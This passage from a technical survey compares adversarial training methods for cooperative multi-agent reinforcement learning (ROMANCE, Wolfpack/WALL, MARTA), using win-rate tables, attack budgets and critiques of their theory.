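| RARL | 72.7 | 65.2 | 56.1 | 46.3 | 38.0 | 31.8 | 25.9 | 18.6 |
| RAP | 81.7 | 73.6 | 64.1 | 53.5 | 42.5 | 33.9 | 25.8 | 14.0 |
| ROMANCE | 89.9 | 86.4 | 81.6 | 75.1 | 66.7 | 57.4 | 48.6 | 41.5 |

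ROMANCE's win rate declines steadily, with no sudden drop just above the training budget. Between eight and fourteen forced actions, each additional one lowers its win rate by about seven percentage points. ROMANCE wins about as often with eleven forced actions as plain QMIX does with six. RAP starts well ahead of RARL but loses its lead by twelve forced actions, so a population of adversaries without ROMANCE's other features gives less protection far beyond the training budget.

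Yuan and colleagues also varied the training budget while testing every team against eight forced actions. Training with 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 forced actions gave win rates of 71.6%, 76.2%, 81.6%, 84.4% and 80.1%. Training with too small a budget clearly lowers the win rate, but the differences among the three largest budgets are too small, given the variation between runs, to identify a best value. Yuan and colleagues suggest that too strong an attacker makes the team overly cautious. If so, the caution did not reduce wins in play without an attacker, where the team trained with ten forced actions won 98.3% of its battles, the highest rate of the five teams.

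They chose $K$ by hand for each map and left an automatic search for the best budget to future work. For random faults, Mannor and colleagues offer a way to choose one. Suppose faults occur independently at each step and an episode contains $m$ of them on average. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the total number of faults is no more than

$$m + \frac{L}{3}\left(1 + \sqrt{1 + \frac{18m}{L}}\right), \qquad L = \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

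If one step in twenty goes wrong in an episode of 60 steps, then $m = 3$, and the formula gives about 8.4 for a probability of 95%. A budget of eight would therefore cover at least 95% of episodes. The formula overestimates the budget needed, since an exact calculation shows that six would be enough. It doesn't apply to a deliberate attacker, because the attacker chooses how often to strike.

### What diversity contributes

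In Yuan and colleagues' pseudocode, RARL, RAP and ROMANCE all use the same forced-action rule and the same penalty for frequent attacks. They differ in that RAP adds a population to RARL, and ROMANCE adds the diversity term and the archive to RAP. On 2s3z, the population raised the win rate under attack by 8 points, and the diversity term and archive together raised it by another 17.5. Averaged over the six maps, the gains were about 12 and 13 points.

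The benefit varied widely between maps. On 3m, where the team is three identical Marines, RARL won 86.1% and ROMANCE added less than four points. On MMM, where the team has ten units of three types, RARL won only 41.5%, fewer than the team trained under random attacks, and ROMANCE won 84.0%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a team with many different units easily overfits to one type of attacker. This fits the results on MMM and 1c3s5z, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because ROMANCE also beat RARL by almost 30 points on 3s_vs_3z, where the team is three identical Stalkers.

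A direct test of the diversity term supports the same conclusion. On 3s_vs_3z, performance dropped when the term's weight $\alpha$ was 0 or 0.01, which gave attackers little or no reward for being different. Above 0.01, the exact weight made little difference. Yuan and colleagues think the archive's rules for selecting and updating attackers help balance damage and diversity.

The sizes of the population and the archive mattered too. With an archive of 15 on 2s3z, training against two or three attackers per generation gave win rates of 66.2% and 68.8% under attack, while four, five and six gave between 79% and 82%. With the population kept at four, an archive of 11 gave 71.2%, the standard 15 gave 81.6%, 17 gave 83.6% and 19 gave 78.8%. Results also varied more from run to run at the smaller settings, with an interval of about ±12 points for the archive of 11 and less than ±1 for the standard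 one. So diversity also makes training more reliable, though a team that meets too few kinds of attacker may still turn out well.

The attackers in ROMANCE's archive differ only in which agent they attack and when. They all use the same rule to pick the forced action, and none attacks more than one agent at a time. In Lee and colleagues' tests, an attack that hits one agent and then the teammates who respond to it reduced ROMANCE's average win rate to 59.1%.

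## Attacking the teammates who come to help (Wolfpack)

ROMANCE's attacker disturbs one agent at a time, which leaves the other agents free to help. Lee and colleagues argue that this makes the attack too easy to adapt to, because the team only has to learn to help the agent under attack. Their Wolfpack attack, named after the way wolves hunt, disturbs one agent for a single step, then spends the next few steps disturbing the teammates most likely to help that agent.

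In a recorded battle on MMM, the attacker made one unit of a plain QMIX team misbehave at step 6. From step 7 to step 9 it forced the actions of four others: the Medivac trying to heal the victim, a unit moving to shield it, and two firing at the enemies attacking it. Without healing or cover, the victim died, and the team went on to lose.

### One attack, step by step

1. At a chosen step $t_{init}$, the attacker picks one agent uniformly at random. It forces the action that gives the lowest $Q_{tot}$ while the teammates' intended actions stay as they are.
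2. It predicts which $m$ teammates will adjust their behaviour most.
3. For the next $t_{WP}$ steps it forces the actions of all $m$ of them at once, by the same value-minimising rule. The first victim is free again.
4. It waits for another good moment, and stops for good after $K_{WP}$ such attacks in an episode.

Lee and colleagues minimise the team value, whereas ROMANCE minimises the victim's own value. This makes very little difference with QMIX, because the action with the lowest $Q_i$ also gives the lowest $Q_{tot}$, even with several victims at once. It can matter with QPLEX, where the weight on each agent depends on the joint action. Each forced action is about as crude as one of ROMANCE's, so the new parts of the attack are the choice of victims and the timing.

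### Predicting who will help

The prediction starts from the damage that the first strike does to the team value. If $\mathbf{a}$ is the joint action the team chose and $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ the one the environment executed, the damage is

$$\Delta Q_{tot} = Q_{tot}(s,\mathbf{a}) - Q_{tot}(s,\hat{\mathbf{a}}).$$

The attacker then works out how a single learning update aimed at reducing this damage would change each teammate's values:

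$$\tilde{Q}_j = Q_j - \alpha\, \frac{\partial \Delta Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_j}\bigg|_{\hat{\mathbf{a}}},$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate. A softmax function turns the old and new values into probabilities over actions, with higher values getting higher probabilities. The $m$ teammates with the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions become the follow-up victims.

This rule finds helpers indirectly, using the size of a hypothetical network update as a proxy for the size of an agent's actual reaction. The agents' networks do not change during a battle, and an agent's real response depends on what it observes at the next step, which the rule never simulates.

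A small calculation gives a better idea of which agents the rule picks. Suppose the update changes only the value of the action that teammate $j$ chose. Let $p_j$ be the softmax probability of that action, and let $w_j$ be the rate at which $Q_{tot}(s,\hat{\mathbf{a}})$ rises with $Q_j$. For a small $\alpha$ the divergence is then roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\, w_j^2\, p_j(1-p_j).$$

The rule favours teammates on whom the team value depends heavily and whose choice of action was a close call. If two teammates have the same $w_j$, one with $p_j = 0.5$ scores about five times as high as one with $p_j = 0.95$. In VDN, which simply adds up the agent values, every $w_j$ equals 1, so only the closeness of the choice matters. (The calculation applies the derivative to the attacked term alone. In VDN the derivatives of the two terms would otherwise cancel for every teammate, leaving nothing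 to rank.)

Another MMM battle suggests that the stand-in can work. The first strike hit agent 8. A simpler rule, which picks the agents whose observations are closest to the victim's, chose agents 3, 4, 7 and 9 for the follow-up attack. That left agent 10 free to heal the victim and agent 2 free to shield it. The divergence rule chose both of those agents, along with agents 6 and 9, which were shooting at the victim's attackers, and the victim died. Lee and colleagues selected this battle as an illustration, so their test of the two rules over many battles, described below, is better evidence.

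### Choosing the moment

The attacker also needs to decide when to begin. For this, Lee and colleagues train a Transformer, a type of neural network for sequences, to predict the coming states and observations from stored battles. The attacker uses these predictions to estimate the total loss of value from an attack that starts at step $t$:

$$\Delta Q^{WP}_t = \sum_{l=t}^{t+t_{WP}} \Delta Q_{tot,l}.$$

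This sum looks as if it counts the same losses several times, since each $Q_{tot}$ already estimates the reward to the end of the episode. In fact it is close to the right quantity. Let $V(s)$ be the value of undisturbed play from state $s$. A forced action at step $l$ costs $V(s_l) - r_l - \gamma V(s_{l+1})$ on average. When these costs are discounted and added up over an attack of $n+1$ steps, the intermediate values cancel:

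$$\sum_{l=t}^{t+n}\gamma^{l-t}\big(V(s_l)-r_l-\gamma V(s_{l+1})\big) = V(s_t) - \sum_{l=t}^{t+n}\gamma^{l-t}r_l - \gamma^{n+1}V(s_{t+n+1}).$$

The right-hand side is what the team could have expected, minus both what it collects during the attack and what it can still expect afterwards. The planner's formula omits the discount weights, which hardly matters with $\gamma = 0.99$ and four steps. The accuracy of the value estimates and predicted states matters much more.

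The attacker does not simply start at the step with the largest predicted loss. It compares the present step with the following 19 and starts now with probability

$$P_t = \frac{\exp(\Delta Q^{WP}_t/T)}{\sum_{l=t}^{t+19}\exp(\Delta Q^{WP}_l/T)}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the predictions influence the timing. If all 20 steps look equally good, the probability of attacking now is 5% at any temperature. If an attack now would do 1 unit more harm to the team than an attack at any of the other 19 steps, the probability is over 99.9% at $T = 0.1$, 89% at $T = 0.2$, 28% at $T = 0.5$ and about 13% at $T = 1$.

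This formula does not depend on the number of attacks left, except that the attacker stops when it has none. Because the attacker looks 20 steps ahead, it is less likely to start an attack now if a later moment looks promising. But it is as likely to use its last attack as its first in the same situation, whereas the best attacker in the two-route example acted differently with one attack left than with two.

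### Training a team against it

Lee and colleagues call their training method WALL (Wolfpack-Adversarial Learning for MARL). It takes a team trained with plain QMIX for one million steps and trains it for three million more under Wolfpack attacks. QMIX updates the team as usual, and the planner learns at the same time.

WALL chooses the forced actions and the follow-up victims directly from the current value networks, so the attack changes whenever the team's values do. It has no attacker policy that learns by trial and error to lower the team's reward, so training doesn't alternate between two learners. WALL also doesn't use ROMANCE's population and archive. Its attacks vary because the first victim is random and the timing is partly random.

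### Four attacked steps can mean ten forced actions

Lee and colleagues give the Wolfpack budget as

$$K = K_{WP} \times (t_{WP} + 1).$$

Wolfpack's budget counts the steps under attack, whereas ROMANCE's formal budget counts every forced action. With three follow-up victims and three follow-up steps, one Wolfpack attack lasts 4 steps but can force up to 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 actions. In general, $K_{WP}$ attacks, each with $m$ follow-up victims and $t_{WP}$ follow-up steps, can force up to $K_{WP}(1 + m\,t_{WP})$ actions.

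Because of this difference, Wolfpack is a special case of ROMANCE's limited policy adversary model only if the budget is restated as the larger number. The attacker must also remember its current group of victims from one step to the next, so the state needs to record that group as well as the remaining budget.

Lee and colleagues gave all attackers the same $K$ in their tests, which they say ensures a fair comparison. EGA, the evolutionary attacker from ROMANCE, strikes one agent per step, so the two units are the same for it, but for Wolfpack they are the same only when $m = 1$. The table converts the settings and adds the win rates of plain QMIX, in per cent.

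| Map | $m$ | Attacked steps | Forced actions, EGA | Forced actions, Wolfpack | QMIX under EGA | QMIX under Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 66.5 | 31.0 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 72.4 | 84.4 |
| 2s3z | 2 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 54.0 | 39.8 |
| 8m | 3 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 71.2 | 11.4 |
| 1c3s5z | 4 | 8 | 8 | 26 | 83.0 | 59.2 |
| MMM | 4 | 8 | 8 | 26 | 70.6 | 10.4 |

The forced-action counts are upper limits, since some victims may be dead or may already have chosen the forced action. The test budgets come from Lee and colleagues' results table. An appendix swaps the figures for 3m and 3s_vs_3z, but each of those maps has one follow-up victim, so the two attackers are equal either way.

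So Wolfpack and EGA can force the same number of actions on only two of the six maps, and the results on those two conflict. On 3m, Wolfpack did far more damage than EGA to plain QMIX, and it cut ROMANCE's win rate from 85.8% to 34.8%. On 3s_vs_3z, all seven teams tested won more often under Wolfpack than under EGA. On the other four maps, Wolfpack could force between 1.75 and 3.25 times as many actions as EGA, and it did more damage to plain QMIX on all four. Some of that damage surely comes from coordination, but the experiment can't separate the effect of coordination from that of the extra forced actions.

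The 2s3z map allows a rough comparison between Wolfpack and single-victim attacks, because Wolfpack's limit there is 14 forced actions. Under Wolfpack, plain QMIX won 39.8% of battles and ROMANCE won 62.4%. When Yuan and colleagues allowed their single-victim attackers 14 forced actions on the same map, QMIX won 2.8% and ROMANCE won 41.5%. The teams and attackers came from different experiments, and the single-victim attackers could spread their strikes over more steps. Still, these results are no evidence that Wolfpack does more harm per forced action than single-victim attacks.

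The fair unit of comparison depends on the threat. A budget in steps works well for a radio jammer that can run for four steps and may disrupt half the team in each. If an intruder can send only four false commands, a budget in forced actions is better. A table of results should give both numbers.

### Results on six maps

Lee and colleagues compared seven kinds of team on the six maps used in ROMANCE, with five training runs each. Besides the methods already described, they included ERNIE, which trains agents to keep their choices stable when their observations change slightly. The table shows mean percentage win rates over the six maps.

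| Team | No attack | Random attacks | EGA | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QMIX | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Random attacks | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| RARL | 92.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
| RAP | 94.7 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| ERNIE | 99.1 | 82.7 | 76.0 | 50.5 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

WALL has the highest mean in every column, including the one with no attack, so its robustness did not come with worse performance when there was no attack. Its 93.4% under Wolfpack is the least surprising result, because it trained against attacks of that kind, although the attackers in the test came from separate training runs, as in ROMANCE's tests. WALL's other scores are more impressive. It beat ROMANCE under EGA on all six maps, though by little more than a point on 3m, and when facing random attacks it beat the team that had trained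 on them.

Under Wolfpack, ROMANCE also finished about four points behind the team trained on random attacks. The gap is small, and the random-attack team's results varied widely between runs on several maps, but it suggests that learning to withstand well-timed attacks on single agents is poor preparation for attacks on several agents at once.

WALL's training also allowed more attacks than ROMANCE's. WALL's settings allow up to 52 forced actions per episode on MMM and on 1c3s5z, whereas Yuan and colleagues trained ROMANCE with eight and six on those maps, respectively. Even on 3m and 3s_vs_3z, with one follow-up victim, WALL's training budget was twice ROMANCE's published one. Lee and colleagues tuned WALL's settings for each map but used published settings for the methods they compared it with. Nobody has reported how ROMANCE would perform with a comparable budget, so WALL's lead may come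 partly from heavier attacks in training as well as from better-chosen victims.

The ranking of EGA and Wolfpack is also less certain than the table suggests. In the rerun, EGA left plain QMIX with 69.6% over these six maps. Yuan and colleagues' original attackers cut it to about 32%, with budgets that were mostly the same or close. That figure is lower than the 39.4% that Wolfpack left. Lee and colleagues draw a single attacker at random from EGA's archive for each evaluation, which may explain part of the large gap between the two EGA figures, but the cause is unclear.

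The main pattern holds for other ways of training a team. Plain VDN won 95.6% of battles undisturbed, 73.8% under EGA and 44.1% under Wolfpack. Plain QPLEX won 98.4%, 57.2% and 33.1%. With WALL, the win rates under Wolfpack rose to 91.0% for VDN and 92.6% for QPLEX. The lowest single win rate with WALL was 71.5%, for VDN on 8m, compared with 24.5% for the plain team.

Recorded battles give some idea of what WALL teams learn. On 8m, the attacker struck the healthier Marines so that they could not cover the first victim. In the plain QMIX team, the victim drew concentrated fire and died. In the WALL team, the unattacked Marines spread out vertically, which divided the enemy's fire, and healthy ones moved forward to protect the victim. On MMM, free units moved in front of the victim and concentrated their fire on the enemies targeting it. These teams have learned to use other agents as helpers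 when the usual ones are attacked. They remain vulnerable to the later attack in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which targets the links between agents instead of their values.

### Stronger attacks and better training

Lee and colleagues ran ablation tests, which change one part of a method at a time. They retrained WALL on 8m and MMM with altered versions of the attack, then tested each resulting team against the standard Wolfpack attack.

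Wolfpack's more sophisticated way of choosing victims and timing mostly made it more useful for training robust teams. Replacing the predicted helpers with the agents whose observations were closest to the victim's made the attack less damaging to plain QMIX, and training against it produced less robust teams. Random timing had the same two effects, as did choosing both the follow-up victims and the timing at random.

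For the first victim, however, choosing at random produced more robust teams on MMM than picking the agent whose worst action would lower $Q_{tot}$ the most, even though the targeted attack was slightly more damaging. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the targeted attack. An attacker that always looks for the most damaging victim tends to return to the same few agents, so the team gets little practice at rescuing the rest.

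The explanation is plausible, and it fits the gains that ROMANCE made from a diverse set of attackers. Kazari and Dán (2026) take a related view in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, modelling a continuum of attackers with different objectives because a deployed team cannot know what its attacker wants. But the test favoured the random choice. The standard Wolfpack attack picks its first victim at random, so only the team trained on random first victims, and not the one trained on the most damaging ones, faced familiar conditions. Testing both teams against both attacks would separate the benefit of varied training from the benefit of having trained on the test conditions.

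Temperature showed a similar pattern. Of the four values tested (0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1), 0.5 gave the most robust teams on both maps. Attacks came at the same few critical moments when the temperature was very low, and at almost any time when it was high. The test attack presumably used the standard temperature of 0.5, which would again favour the team trained with it.

Too many victims can also stop a team from learning. On 8m, robustness improved as the number of follow-up victims, $m$, rose to three, then fell when $m$ was four. With four follow-up victims, the attacker controls half the team for three steps in a row, leaving few units to practise a rescue. On MMM, which has ten units, four follow-up victims gave the best result. Lee and colleagues say they keep $m$ below $\lfloor (n-1)/2 \rfloor$, where $n$ is the team size and the brackets mean rounding down. But their final settings equal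 that number on every map, so the follow-up attack always hits just under half the team.

The number and length of attacks had similar limits. On 8m, training with two attacks per episode produced the best team. One attack was too mild, and more than two made it hard to learn any defence. On MMM, four attacks worked best, but Lee and colleagues tried no more than four, so the best number there may be higher. On both maps, three follow-up steps worked best and four did worse.

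The main experiments tested each map with fewer attacks than WALL had trained on. On 8m it trained with two attacks and was tested with one, and on MMM it trained with four and was tested with two. Training with more attacks than expected might therefore help, up to the point where learning suffers. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) reports a comparable limit for a different method on the map 3s_vs_5z. Small values of its robustness parameter clearly improved performance under conditions that differed from training, but large values made the team too conservative and lowered its win rate.

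## Paying for each fault or capping the total (MARTA)

In ROMANCE and Wolfpack, the designers set the attacker's number of strikes by hand for each map. *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead penalizes the attacker for every strike, so the number of strikes depends on how much harm each one does. The method is called MARTA (Multi-Agent Robust Training Algorithm), and a variant, MARTA-B, adds a hard cap. A revised version, *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026), appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML.

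### A Switcher and an Adversary

In ROMANCE, the attacker learns whom to hit and when, and a fixed rule supplies the forced action. MARTA learns both parts. Each step runs as follows:

1. The agents propose their intended actions, and a policy called the Adversary proposes a faulty action for every agent.
2. A second policy, the Switcher, picks one agent to malfunction or leaves them all alone. With $N$ agents it has $N+1$ choices.
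3. If it picks agent $i$, the environment executes the faulty action for that agent and the intended actions of all the others.

The faulty action can be random, like that of a robot whose sensors have failed, or the one that lowers the team's expected return the most. The worst-case Adversary learns with QMIX, with the negative of the team's reward as its own. The Switcher learns with soft actor-critic, a standard single-agent algorithm. The team can use QMIX, VDN or MADDPG, a multi-agent method that also handles continuous actions.

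A fault may last longer than one step. In the pseudocode, it ends after each step with a fixed probability, and the Switcher incurs the penalty again for every step the fault continues. The listed settings for this probability run from 0.5 to 0.95, so the average fault would last between one and two steps.

MARTA's attacker uses a design from work on a single agent whose actions are costly. *Timing is Everything* (Mguni, Sootla and colleagues, 2022) considers problems such as trading with transaction costs or steering with limited fuel. One policy proposes an action and another decides whether the action is worth its cost. Control theorists call this impulse control, or switching control when the choice is among several modes of operation.

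### The price and the strike rule

For a given team policy, the Switcher maximises

$$v_S(s) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t) + c\,\mathbb{I}(g_t \neq 0)\big)\Big].$$

Here $R$ is the team's reward, $g_t$ is the Switcher's choice (0 for no fault) and $c$ is the Switcher's penalty for each fault. The Switcher's objective is therefore to minimize the sum of the team's return and its fault penalties.

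Let $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$ be the expected value of that sum after joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$, assuming the best play afterwards. Mguni and colleagues show that the Switcher should strike when

$$\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q(s,\mathbf{a}) \;-\; \min_{i,\,a_i}\,\max_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} Q\big(s,(a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i})\big) \;>\; c,$$

where $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except agent $i$. The first term is the value when every agent works. The second is the value after the most harmful fault, once the teammates have made the best of it. If these are 10 and 7, the Switcher strikes at any price below 3. (The main text of the 2025 paper prints the rule with the sign reversed, which would make the Switcher strike where faults do least harm. The appendix repeats the error once, then gives the rule the right way round in a later proposition.)

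Because $Q$ includes later collisions, a fault that does no immediate harm but leaves a car blocking a junction can still cause damage that exceeds the penalty for each fault.

### The same route under a price and under a cap

A price per strike and a cap on the number of strikes can lead to different attacks, as Route A from the two-route example shows. Its three steps have rewards of 1, 1 and 5, and a strike removes the reward of one step. With a price per strike, the Switcher strikes every step whose reward is above the price, so it strikes all three steps at a price of 0.5 and only the last at a price of 2. It can strike exactly twice only at a price of 1, where it gains and loses nothing by striking either of the first two steps, so one, two and three strikes are equally good for it. With a cap of two, it strikes the last step and one of the first two.

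Two strikes can be best at a price of $c$ per strike only if the second adds at least $c$ to the damage and the third adds at most $c$. On route A the successive strikes add 5, 1 and 1, so this holds only when $c = 1$. If a task has a backup, so that the first strike does nothing and the second destroys everything, no price makes the attacker choose a single strike.

With a price, the Switcher also strikes some plans more times than others. The table compares route A with route B, which has a reward of 2 at each step. The Switcher minimises the "sum", which is the team's return plus the payments.

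| Price | Strikes on A | Return of A | Sum for A | Strikes on B | Return of B | Sum for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 3 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

When each strike carries a penalty of 1.5 for the attacker, route A gives the higher return, although B is better against any attacker limited to one or two strikes. The Switcher gains from making three strikes on B, the steadier route, but only one on A. Reports of scores against a penalized attacker should therefore include the number of strikes.

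The penalty $c$ for each fault is in units of reward, so a value chosen for one task is hard to reuse in another. In Mguni and colleagues' experiments, teams earned about −50 per episode in a traffic task and less than 1 in a foraging task. A penalty of 1 would be trivial in the traffic task but would exceed the average team's reward for a whole episode of foraging. Mguni and colleagues concede that the right $c$ is not always obvious, and they give this as their reason for introducing MARTA-B.

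Still, a penalty for each fault has one attraction that a cap lacks. An untrained team earns little reward that a fault could take away, so early faults are rarely worth the penalty to the adversary. Faults become worthwhile as the team improves, and stop being worthwhile in situations it has learned to handle. Training could therefore follow a sensible progression that nobody had to design.

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) describes the more general relation between penalizing each fault and capping the total. It considers a single agent that must keep some cost, such as a measure of danger, within a budget. The usual method adds the cost to the objective with a weight, as a penalty per fault does, and this controls the average cost over many episodes. An attacker held to two strikes on average could strike once in half the episodes and three times in the rest. To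 enforce a hard limit in every episode, Sootla and colleagues put the remaining budget into the state, as ROMANCE does, and attach an unbounded penalty to exceeding the budget. They also learned one policy for a range of budgets by drawing the starting budget at random during training. Researchers could use an attacker trained this way to test a team against many caps without training a new attacker for each.

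### A cap on all of training

MARTA-B gives the Switcher a fixed number $n$ of malfunctions:

$$n - \sum_{k}\sum_{t_k \ge 0} \mathbb{I}\big(g_{t_k} \neq 0\big) \;\ge\; 0.$$

Mguni and colleagues define $k$ as the index of the training episode, and the sum runs over all episodes, so as written the cap applies to the whole of training. With $n = 10$ and 10,000 training episodes, the team would meet one fault per thousand episodes on average, and none after the Switcher had used its ten. ROMANCE's budget $K$, by contrast, resets every episode.

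The rest of the description leaves unclear whether the cap applies to each episode or to all of training. It defines the counter of remaining faults, $y_t$, by a sum over time steps and doesn't mention episodes. *Sauté RL*, the method the counter comes from, sets it to its full value at the start of each episode. MARTA-B's pseudocode has no line that lowers or refills the counter, and it still applies the penalty $c$ to every fault. Anyone who implements the variant has to settle these points. The choice of cap matters because a cap per episode defines a worst case that a finished team can face after training, while a cap on all of training limits only how much practice the team gets and leaves the finished team's worst case undefined.

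The proof for the capped version has the same difficulty. It consists only of a citation to a theorem by Sootla and colleagues, which covers one decision maker in an environment that doesn't learn, whereas in MARTA-B the team is learning too. If the cap applied to each episode, a direct proof would be easy enough for a table of values, because the pair $(s,y)$ would contain everything the attacker needs. A cap across all of training would be harder to handle, because the team's policy would have changed by the time the attacker used a strike it had saved.

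### Who pays, and what the minimax claim covers

The main theoretical claim is that the game between team and Switcher has a single value, whichever side commits first:

$$v^*(s) = \min_{g}\max_{\pi} v(s \mid \pi, g) = \max_{\pi}\min_{g} v(s \mid \pi, g).$$

Results like this apply to zero-sum games. MARTA's game is not zero-sum when $c$ is positive, because the Switcher's penalty for each fault is not added to the team's reward. Mguni and colleagues acknowledge this and that non-zero-sum games often have no reliable solution method, but they argue that MARTA's structure makes it an exception.

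In the formula, $v$ is the team's return and does not include $c$. Taken literally, the minimising Switcher would strike wherever a fault does any harm, regardless of $c$. The proof instead repeatedly applies an update that adds $c$ whenever the Switcher strikes, so it arrives at the value of the "sum" in the table above, which is the value of a game in which the team receives $c$ for each fault it suffers.

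The two games can have different solutions. At a price of 1.5, the sum is larger for route B (4.5 against 3.5), so the calculation sends the team down B. There the Switcher strikes three times and the team earns nothing. On route A it would have earned 2. Mguni and colleagues also claim that at the solution no agent can raise the team's reward by changing its policy, but an agent that chooses the route for the team could do so here by switching to A. (The comparison comes out the same with a discount factor just below one, which the theory requires.)

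A hard cap on the number of faults, with no penalty for each one, would remove this problem. The Switcher's only objective would then be to reduce the team's return, so the two sides' interests would be exactly opposed.

A second gap is that the strike rule has teammates choose their best actions after the faulty action is known. During play, they choose before it or at the same time, and each sees only its own observations. Suppose two robots each press one of two buttons, and the team earns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If the healthy robot can see which button the faulty one pressed, it presses the same one and the fault does no damage. If both press at once, a worst-case fault leaves the team with 0 when the healthy robot is predictable, and with 0.5 on average when it picks at random. With a penalty of 0.2 per fault, the rule would not strike, even though a real attacker would have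 good reason to.

The argument does establish that the update has a single fixed point. Each application shrinks the distance between any two sets of value estimates to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so repeating the update leads to the same values from any starting point. One step in the printed proof is false, since it would make striking and waiting equally valuable everywhere, but the result holds without it. The corresponding version of Q-learning then converges with probability one if it keeps a separate entry for every state and action, keeps visiting all of them and lowers its learning rate suitably. The result also assumes that the Adversary always finds the most harmful action. Mguni and colleagues say this when they present the revised version, where they reduce the Adversary to its best response before stating the theorem.

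Under some extra technical conditions, the paper extends the result to linear function approximation, which estimates values as a weighted sum of fixed features. The error of the limit is then at most $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ times the smallest error that those features allow, or about seven times at $\gamma = 0.99$. Two of the assumptions behind all the results are hard to reconcile. The process must be ergodic, which means roughly that it keeps returning to the same situations, and the total number of faults must be finite. But if situations keep recurring, a Switcher that strikes whenever a certain one recurs will cause infinitely many faults. MARTA-B's counter creates a similar problem because it only goes down, so the process never returns to its earlier states.

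The proofs do not cover the systems in the experiments, where deep networks represent the team, the Adversary and the Switcher, and all learn at once. They are best read as support for the strike rule in small problems with known values. They do not guarantee that a QMIX team trained with MARTA has reached its best worst-case policy.

### Faults that nobody aims

Mguni and colleagues say their concern is malfunction, such as a factory robot failing, and malfunctions are not timed to do the most damage. The best policy can depend on whether faults are random or aimed. Suppose each step of the two routes fails independently with probability $q$. Route A then averages $7(1-q)$ and route B averages $6(1-q)$, so A is better for any $q<1$. B is better against an attacker who can aim a single strike. A team that trains against aimed faults may therefore give up reward to guard against attacks that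 never happen.

There is still a reasonable case for aiming the faults. If one step in fifty fails, the valuable third step of route A fails in only one episode in fifty, so the team gets hardly any practice at recovering from that failure. A Switcher provides that practice. The argument is convincing for learning to recover but much weaker for choosing between plans, because that choice depends on the true frequency of faults.

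Other researchers had already used adversaries to simulate failures. RADAR, from *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*, trains competing teams of varying size so that a system can withstand changes in its agents caused by updates or by hardware and software failures. *Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2024) adds an attention mechanism, rather than an adversary, to help agents pick out important information after a fault. It also changes how training samples stored experience, because steps before and after a fault affect learning unevenly.

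Training with more faults does not always help. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026) studies teams of drones that may lose members mid-episode. Training with a failure probability of 0.0005 led to longer completion times, while training with 0.002 gave results closer to those of teams trained without failures. Varying the number of drones in training was enough to keep performance up after a loss. This doesn't show that training with MARTA's faults is unnecessary, because a drone that drops out is an easier problem than one that keeps acting wrongly.

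### Gains over the plain algorithms

In the 2025 version, Mguni and colleagues tested MARTA on three tasks. In Traffic Junction, cars must cross intersections on a grid without colliding. In Level-Based Foraging, four agents on a five-by-five grid collect a food item that may take several of them at once to collect. In SimpleTag, a group of pursuers chases an evader. Each comparison used three training runs per method. The table gives the final return, averaged over the last five evaluations, with the standard deviation between runs.

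| Task | Algorithm | Plain | With MARTA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction | QMIX | −54.2 ± 1.1 | −48.2 ± 4.7 | 11.1% |
| Traffic Junction | VDN | −40.1 ± 2.2 | −24.9 ± 0.8 | 37.8% |
| Foraging | QMIX | 0.65 ± 0.28 | 0.94 ± 0.04 | 44.6% |
| Foraging | VDN | 0.94 ± 0.002 | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 3.2% |
| SimpleTag | QMIX | 395 ± 15 | 480 ± 26 | 21.4% |
| SimpleTag | MADDPG | 267 ± 9 | 298 ± 6 | 11.2% |

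The revision added SMACv2 to the benchmarks, and Mguni and colleagues report gains above 100% for both QMIX and VDN on a StarCraft map with three Marines.

MARTA has the higher mean in every row, but the percentage gains are a poor guide to the size of the effect because they depend on where zero falls on each task's reward scale. They also rest on very few runs. Plain QMIX's standard deviation of 0.28 in foraging is large enough that one failed run out of three could account for most of the 44.6% gain. Plain VDN reached 0.94 on the same task with faults twice as frequent, so replacing QMIX with VDN helped about as much as adding MARTA to QMIX.

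In Traffic Junction, QMIX with MARTA finished ahead of plain QMIX but learned more slowly. The area under its learning curve, which adds up performance over all of training, was 42% worse. Elsewhere, the 2025 paper describes reporting each method's best checkpoint, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate because it keeps the luckiest evaluation.

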